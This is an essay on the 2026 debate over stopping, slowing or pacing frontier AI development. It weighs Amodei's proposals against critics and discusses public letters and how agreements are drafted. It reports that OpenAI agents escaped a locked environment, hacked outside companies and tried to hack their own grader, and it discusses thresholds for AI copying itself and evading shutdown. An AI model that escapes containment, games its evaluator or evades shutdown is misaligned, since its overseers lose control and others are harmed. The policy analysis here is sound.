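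These results support the concerned side on the speed of AI progress. Several sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. That argument is weaker now that forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner than they did. The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI will develop dangerous goals or whether people will respond in time. The sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk at about one in a thousand, so that estimate could be right even if their benchmark forecasts were wrong.

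### Has anyone settled a crux?

At least one of the questions now has an answer. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving one of a group of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, which satisfies the question in substance, although the formal rules leave the decision to a panel. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned participants 10%, so the sceptics did not always expect less of AI than the concerned participants did.

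The proof should have little effect on the dispute. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a result instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% instead of about 24%. The proof was a poor crux because both groups already thought AI would become very good at mental work. It came years before the deadline, so it may have surprised some of them more than they expected, but finding out would require a new round of forecasts.

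Another question may be close to an answer. It was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, and the question was one of their most informative. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and OpenAI paused its training. A concerned participant could reasonably count that as a yes, but a sceptic could reply that pausing training doesn't disable a system, and that agents trying to raise a test score weren't seeking power.

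The METR question runs until the end of 2030. The July break-in is relevant because the agents got out of a locked environment and into computers they hadn't been given access to. But the question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that AI can devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting, and a break-in alone doesn't establish all three. The wording also leaves unclear what counts as evading shutdown. An AI that keeps a spare copy on a rented server could evade a simple shutdown, which is much easier than hiding from a government that is searching for it. If the two sides don't decide in advance which of these counts, they could end up disagreeing about whether their best crux has been settled.

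## The choice between stopping, slowing and pressing on

Companies and governments are already deciding how fast to develop AI, so they can't wait until 2030 for METR's answer. By late 2026 people had settled into three main positions. Some wanted to stop frontier development until someone could show it was safe, some wanted to slow it down, and others wanted to continue at full speed with ordinary safeguards such as liability law and voluntary audits.

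### The three positions

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He thinks the only sensible response is to "stop the car". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, offers a more detailed plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead. Both this pause and the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's petition are conditional.

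Amodei's September essay takes the middle position, that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have, while training and technical progress continue. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

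President Trump wants to press on. In September he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip designer Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, told companies frightened of their own unreleased models to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The White House Accord follows the same approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight.

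Pressing on at full speed still leaves some safeguards in place. Sacks points out that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for compensation, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. The government can also act against particular models. In June 2026 it used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. A defender of full speed can argue that such targeted action deals with real dangers as they appear, whereas a general slowdown also delays harmless work.

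Some of the disagreement between people who want to slow AI development and people who want full speed is about words. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that opponents of the July appeal by AI company employees want progress that is fast by historical standards, and that most of the signatories want it to be at least that fast. It quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Opponents who don't believe AI progress could speed up that much have little reason to object to a rule against it, except for the burden of the rule itself.

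### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September argument depends on four premises:

1. AI capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to control them.
2. Researchers can now use extra time well.
3. Rivals can be persuaded or required to slow down too.
4. The benefits that a slowdown delays are worth less than the risk it removes.

All four have serious critics. If the first is false, there is no need to slow down. If the second or third is false, slowing down may achieve nothing or hand the lead to someone less careful.

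### Could capabilities outrun control?

Amodei gives two reasons for thinking so. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, whose victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

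The most developed objection is that the outside world limits how quickly AI can change anything. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. A company building an AI to book travel has to let it fail in real conditions so that it can learn, which takes time. People may also refuse to try the system while it still has bugs. If every powerful use of AI arrives this gradually, regulators will see each one coming and can treat it much as they treat cars or medicines.

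This objection is convincing for products that need customers, but less so for AI research, which a company can test on its own computers, and for hacking, since the July agents didn't need anyone to adopt them. In the joint article he signed with the *AI 2027* group, Narayanan himself warned of a secret burst of progress inside a company. The objection therefore narrows Amodei's first premise without refuting it. The case for limiting what developers do with unreleased models is stronger than the case for slowing the spread of AI through hospitals and offices.

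Amodei's main legal proposal fits this distinction fairly well. He suggests a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. As described, the wait would not stop the developer from selling the model to a hospital.

### What could researchers do with the time?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to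 build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

The difference Amodei describes is real. The July break-in gave researchers a serious failure to study, and the models of 2023 could not have produced one like it. But the argument could also justify waiting again, because researchers will learn even more from the models of 2028. To avoid this, he has to add that researchers can learn enough from current models and that the next ones may be too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. He makes the second point when he warns about a more capable swarm.

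When Amodei dismisses the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, he considers only whether the time would have helped alignment research. Governments could have used it to write laws, train auditors and start talks with each other, none of which requires a model that can deceive anyone. He now counts public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. He makes a good case that 2023 was a bad time to pause for alignment research, but a weaker one that a pause would have been useless. In his defence, six months is too short to build an inspection system, and voters might have been less willing to accept a second pause after one over chatbots.

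Other critics think a year or two is far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the work with AI. Amodei wrote in November that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and describes his position as a belief that companies can manage the danger through good engineering and moderate caution.

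This disagreement is a crux because resolving it would change which option some people should favour. Someone who favours pacing and then learns that alignment will take 15 years of basic research should probably favour stopping instead. Someone who wants to stop and then learns that current methods would work if companies applied them carefully should be content with pacing. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help a little to resolve the disagreement, because outsiders could see how well the methods work on unreleased models.

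### Would rivals slow down too?

At American companies, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to Garekar. Amodei also relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in it.

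China is a harder problem. According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Trump told reporters that the US leads in AI and that he wants to keep it that way. He said that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he thinks won't happen. The best version of his argument is that an American slowdown could make everyone less safe by letting a less careful government take the lead and control the most powerful AI. The first reactions abroad gave this argument some support. Within days of Amodei's essay, Chinese state media called the idea of a slowdown an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

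How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that their main task is not to squander it. *America First*, an online essay, starts from the claim that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. It points out that the US needs China's cooperation only if China could otherwise overtake it, and asks whether the US could pace progress alone. Amodei wants to combine pacing with strict export controls on chips, so that the lead doesn't shrink while American companies wait.

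Lifland accepts that there is a lead but thinks it is much shorter than the many years he considers necessary, so his plan needs an agreement with China. The China objection therefore gets stronger as the proposed delay gets longer, from weak against a 60-day wait to strong against a ten-year stop without a treaty.

Trump's argument also assumes that the winner of the race will control the AI it builds. If Amodei's first premise is true, a country could win the race and still lose control of its AI. The agents that broke into outside companies in July belonged to OpenAI, an American developer. A lead over China would not have prevented the break-ins, although it might have given OpenAI more time to investigate them.

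### Is the delay worth its cost?

Amodei takes seriously the harm delay could do. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He doesn't put numbers on the trade-off, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of a world population of just over eight billion. Suppose AI would soon prevent every one of those deaths, which is far more than Amodei expects. A year's delay would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.7 percentage point increase in the chance that everyone dies. The median concerned participant in the 2023 forecasting study put the risk at 20%, and should accept the delay if it removes more than about 4% of that risk. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, and should refuse the delay even if it eliminated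 the risk.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point falls to about 0.07 percentage points. The sceptic should then accept a year's delay, but only if it removed about 60% of the risk. The case for delay is stronger if we count future generations and weaker if we count economic growth. So people who share Amodei's hopes for medicine can reasonably disagree about his conclusion, and they disagree most about long delays. A two-week delay does about a twenty-sixth as much harm as a year's delay, so even the sceptic might accept it.

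Slowing down may also delay the benefits less than it seems to. As Rao (2026) puts it in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In June, for example, a government ban prompted by doubts about safety kept Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks. A serious accident could lead to a much longer ban.

### Is a small slowdown enough?

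Häggström thinks Amodei's plan makes almost no difference to the danger. In September he described it as slowing the car in the fog from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, but after the November essay he decided that 85 was closer. He changed his mind because of Anthropic's voluntary first step, a promise not to use each new frontier model to improve future models during the first 14 days after training. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, and no progress happens during the waits, the promise delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

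The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect in more detail. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive. All of them are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

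These figures assume that developers apply the wait consistently. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, but wants longer waits and limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

Häggström is right that the promised slowdown is small. Even the 60–90 day version would provide less than half of the extra year that Amodei says researchers could use well. Amodei also proposes other measures, and he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But if Amodei is right that a year or two is needed, his initial figures are too low.

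It is less clear that stopping is the right alternative. Häggström's analogy has only one car, but if Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, the world is not obviously safer. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, quotes this remark in a commentary on Amodei's essay. Häggström answers on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Raising awareness matters because a leading company that closed its laboratories out of fear might change the minds of voters and legislators in a way that essays don't.

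Sacks and Häggström agree that Anthropic doesn't need to wait for anyone else before stopping. But Sacks would leave the decision to each company, while Häggström thinks Anthropic has a duty to stop.

The picture also assumes the driver can't see anything. A slower car is safer in ordinary fog because the driver has time to react to what appears. Amodei thinks we can learn a good deal about where the danger lies by testing current models. If Häggström is right that we can learn almost nothing this way, any speed is too fast. The two could make progress by saying in advance which test results they would accept as a warning.

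### Who gains from a slowdown?

People on both sides of the debate suspect that calls to slow down serve the companies making them. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, makes a similar charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but he wants stricter regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and did not delay its stock market listing, and he argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

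Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who is paid as much as the engineers, with money from the company's own backers, is hardly independent.

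Trump raised the opposite suspicion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, since the same rules are unlikely to both protect the leading companies and ruin them.

The charge is easier to judge one proposal at a time. Compulsory audits have fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A waiting period for frontier models mostly restrains the leaders and lets others catch up. An agreed limit on everyone's progress would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Amodei promotes coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and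 says that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to capture its regulator would usually ask for both protections.

Karpf's argument is a good reason to give the decisions to public authorities with real powers rather than let Anthropic design the rules. But even if the suspicion were entirely justified, it would not show that slowing down is a mistake.

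### Two camps or two plans?

People who agree that AI could end humanity disagree about whether to race to superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, divides them into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think someone will build it anyway and their own company or country should do so first. Camp B doesn't want a race to superintelligence at all.

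Members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed a short statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. Tegmark offered the 2025 superintelligence petition to the heads of all the leading US developers, and none signed. In his account, Camp A prefers voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before companies can sell them.

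The distinction identifies a real disagreement that the 2023 statement concealed, but it fits the debate less well a year later. Amodei rejects a stop, as Camp A would, but he now wants compulsory testing and a government power to block the training of dangerous models. One reader of Tegmark's post already fit neither camp in 2025. The reader wanted people to try for global coordination and also invest in safety in case that failed, but thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone.

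Other readers objected to asking people which side they were on. They feared this would turn opinions into group identities, as in American politics, where many people now judge climate change by party loyalty. A defender replied that the two groups have very different aims, which would lead to very different outcomes, and that the post ends an alliance that had lumped them together. An OpenAI employee objected to the petition itself, because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban might drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answers that experts can settle the wording once a ban has political support.

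*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, divides the work into two plans instead of dividing people into two groups. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can prefer one plan and still want the other to succeed. The post also argues that Plan 2 gets much more money, so an extra donation to Plan 1 may achieve more even if Plan 1 is less likely to work.

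In research, the two plans help each other. A treaty would give alignment researchers time to finish their work, and that time is more useful if they know how to use it. Someone who thinks a treaty has only a 10% chance should still want people to prepare for it, and someone who distrusts alignment research should still want it done in case the treaty fails.

They compete when Plan 2 involves building the most capable models. Amodei accepts that Anthropic influences other companies most when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers still far from adequate. Alignment researchers at universities don't face this problem, nor do companies that study dangerous behaviour in models they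 already have.

Some readers also doubted that Plan 1 would be good even if it succeeded. One listed reasons a thoughtful person might doubt it: a long pause could become unstable, the bureaucracy needed to enforce it could stifle all kinds of innovation, and governments may not agree to anything serious until they have seen a frightening demonstration. People who think alignment is fairly easy also have to worry more about misuse of AI, which a pause alone doesn't prevent. People with these doubts could still support Plan 1 if its advocates offered a version with an end date or a stated condition for resuming.

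### The dispute over open-weight models

The arguments people make about pace don't predict what they think about open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

On 24 July 2026, 235 companies and organisations connected with AI published a letter in favour of open-weight models. Microsoft led the effort, and the signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology with a handful of providers. Open weights, they said, let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

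Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights. The two positions conflicted most clearly on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The signatories defended it as a common and legitimate technique, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on companies that do it on an industrial scale.

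| Company | Slowing frontier development | The open-weights letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed it | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Altman supported it | Signed later |
| Microsoft | Nadella indicated agreement | Led the effort |
| Nvidia | Huang considers the risks overblown | Signed |

OpenAI and Microsoft therefore sided with Anthropic on pace and with Nvidia on openness. Commercial interests may explain part of this, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whereas Anthropic sells access to models it keeps to itself. But people can also favour both pacing and openness on principle. If they worry about a secret burst of progress inside one company, they may want more outsiders to be able to inspect what companies build.

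Open weights strengthen Amodei's second premise, because they let alignment researchers who don't work for a frontier developer study a capable model in detail. But they weaken his third, because they help rivals catch up and so reduce the lead that a cautious country could give up by slowing down. Developers also can't recall weights they have released. A regulator can tell one developer not to use a new model for AI research for 90 days, but once the weights are public, it would have to give the same order to everyone who has downloaded them.

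## Writing a text that people can sign for different reasons

Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia could all sign the letter on open weights while disagreeing about how fast AI should advance. When people are unlikely to settle an underlying dispute in time, drafters can do the same by stating what people should do and leaving out why. A legal scholar and a philosopher worked out much of the theory behind this approach in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2023, campaigners and AI company employees have tried it in four public statements, ranging from a single sentence to a long list of policies.

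### Agreement without a shared theory

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), partly to explain how judges with opposed philosophies can decide cases together. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Three people can vote for the same law, one because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another because he worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third because she hopes an obscure species will yield a medicine.

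People can also agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, and then disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein generally wanted judges to do the reverse, deciding the case in front of them and saying little about theory. He thought that, besides saving time, this meant the losing side lost less, because the court hadn't rejected its whole outlook, and that it let the law change as people's views did.

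In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. People with incompatible religious or moral doctrines accept the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A believer may support freedom of conscience because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms.

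Sunstein was mainly concerned with particular decisions, and Rawls with the basic rules of a society, which he expected people to keep on moral grounds even after their own side had gained power. A company that wants to reassure its customers and a campaigner who fears extinction can have an incompletely theorized agreement on audits. A common limit on the pace of AI needs something closer to the stability Rawls wanted, because whichever company pulls ahead will be tempted to leave, and one that supported the limit only as a truce while it was behind would have no moral reason to stay.

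A few historical cases suggest that researchers have more influence when they agree on policy. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their openness encouraged public debate and informed policymakers. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to common policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left an exaggerated impression of a divided field, and researchers missed a chance to press together for responsible development. Three cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the treaty also suited the American and Soviet governments.

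If a text leaves out the signatories' reasons, they may not know where their agreement ends until something unexpected happens. For example, people who supported audits for different reasons could split over a model that is biased but not dangerous. A quick deal can also end a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst result is a text in which people agree only that developers should act "responsibly", because that settles neither the theory nor the policy. A certification scheme with named tests would at least make clear what developers have to do.

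### Promises that depend on an event

When people disagree about what will happen, drafters can also use conditional commitments, which are promises to act if a stated event occurs or if specified other parties do the same. For example, a developer might promise to stop training if a model can copy itself to outside computers and evade shutdown. Someone who expects this next year and someone who thinks it will never happen can both sign, because neither has to accept the other's forecast.

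The expected cost of signing is

m + q × c

where c is the cost of the promised action, q is the chance of having to take it, and m is the cost of the machinery (tests, inspectors and legal powers) that people must build beforehand. Suppose that slowing down would cost a company $10 billion and the machinery would cost it $200 million. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance of the event expects to pay $300 million, which is 3% of the cost of slowing down today. A worried colleague who sees a 50% chance expects to pay $5.2 billion, but thinks that slowing down would be worth far more than it costs if the event occurred.

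The formula also helps explain why people argue about measurement. The company has to act when testers report the event, even if they are wrong. If their test never misses the dangerous ability but raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, the sceptic's chance of having to slow down is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11%, and the expected cost rises to about $1.3 billion. A worried person would object more to a test that misses dangerous models.

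In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders tried to hold three companies to promises of this kind, in a letter that *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if an AI reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. OpenAI said the same year that it would halt further development of AI with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders told the companies, "That moment is here," citing the July break-in and the use of AI to create new viruses.

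The companies had written these thresholds themselves and could largely judge whether a model had reached them. Several outside experts thought the July break-in might have crossed OpenAI's critical threshold, but the company had not confirmed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In August OpenAI invoked the threshold for a model called Astra, locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still intended to release it soon. So Sanders and OpenAI also disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted a pause in AI development, while OpenAI could reply that it had promised to halt only until it had safeguards.

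Some sceptics object to the machinery itself. In the example, it accounts for $200 million of the sceptic's $300 million bill, and the sceptic has to pay that even if the event never occurs. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hobble the US against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). Other people fear a world authority over AI more than they fear AI, so for them m is very high. They may also suspect that an agency set up to slow AI will find reasons to slow it, which raises q. Drafters can lower m by starting with machinery that is useful anyway, such as better tests and incident reporting.

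### Four public statements

Besides a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, legal liability and public money for safety research.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists leaders of most of the top AI companies among the statement's supporters. The superintelligence petition followed in October 2025, and *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

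| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence petition, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction | Lost jobs and freedoms, threats to national security, extinction | AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development |
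| Addressed to | AI companies, then governments | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Timing | At once, for at least six months | None | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Prepare now, slow down only if necessary |
| Signatories | 31,810, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Over 300 at first, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | 134,015, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | 1,386 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
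| Who stayed out or objected | Critics who thought it overstated the risk or proposed the wrong remedy | Meta's leaders, and everyone at Amazon and Hugging Face, without a joint explanation | Heads of the leading US developers; critics who feared a global authority | Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes tight control of AI; few if any staff of SpaceX's AI division |

The totals are not directly comparable, because anyone could sign the superintelligence petition, but only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the July appeal. The petition's total also differs by source, with 71,390 on its own page and 134,015 on the institute's list of open letters. CIO Dive noted the absence of Amazon and Hugging Face in 2023, but a missing name doesn't prove that someone refused to sign. For example, *We Should Slow Down* (2026) is "categorically in favor" of the July appeal, but its author was on holiday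 while the appeal was circulating.

### Why asking for more costs signatures

Each extra demand gives someone a reason not to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that the center had avoided a menu of 30 possible interventions because that "dilutes the message", according to a news report reposted by techyes. This helped persuade the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign the sentence. But the sentence didn't require them to do anything differently, and all three companies went on building more capable models.

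The superintelligence petition asks for much more, although it is also only one sentence long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what such a prohibition could involve. MIRI wants development halted. The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict some AI research.

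Scher and colleagues point out that people could support a halt because they fear unemployment or misuse, even if they aren't worried about misaligned AI. That would be an incompletely theorized agreement, but it would be harder to maintain once people saw the terms. Scher and colleagues' draft would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and they accept that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. Someone who opposes superintelligence for now could still reject those terms.

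Dean Ball made a similar objection to the petition in 2025, before he joined OpenAI. He argued that any practical version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with dangerous powers. Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. Tegmark is right that campaigners can establish a goal before they have a plan, but Ball's objection shows that they can't assume everyone who shares the goal will accept the plan.

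The petition's most conciliatory clause, "until proven safe", may have put Ball off. Mowshowitz (2025) reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The clause worried Ball because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, since he assumed the drafters had added it to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball had predicted his own reaction correctly. Either way, drafters should test a compromise on the people they hope to win over.

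### Did *Pacing the Frontier* avoid the problem?

Ball signed the July 2026 appeal. He didn't know whether or when people would need to slow AI development, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. His change of position is some of the best evidence that wording matters, though his new job and the events of the intervening year may have influenced him too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the letter's drafters with asking for preparation instead of a slowdown, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the danger of extinction. He thinks they said about as much as they could without losing important signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language, Axios reported.

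The appeal has more content than the extinction statement, because it names a government and a task for it, but much less than the pause letter. The signatories left open who would decide to slow down, what evidence would justify it and how much slowing would be enough. One of them, Lauren Deason of Meta, wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing means. The drafters won broad support for building the tools by postponing the argument about when to use them, so they avoided the trade-off between content and support only for that first step.

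The support was also narrower than it looks. On 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Andrew Trask, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, used slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would make these percentages poor estimates of how many employees agreed, but they don't show that a majority did.

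The appeal also needed a response from people who couldn't sign it. Readers of Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about whether those people would respond. One reader thought the appeal would fail because the US government doesn't want international bodies to control important decisions about AI. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals make it politically safer for them to act. By September, Trump was still dismissing the case for a slowdown, which so far supports the first reader's view.

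### What the signatories thought they were signing

By 28 July, 70 people had added public comments to *Pacing the Frontier*, which is an unusually clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague David Clyde was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta expected good outcomes to be most likely. Both wanted the option to slow down in case things changed. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

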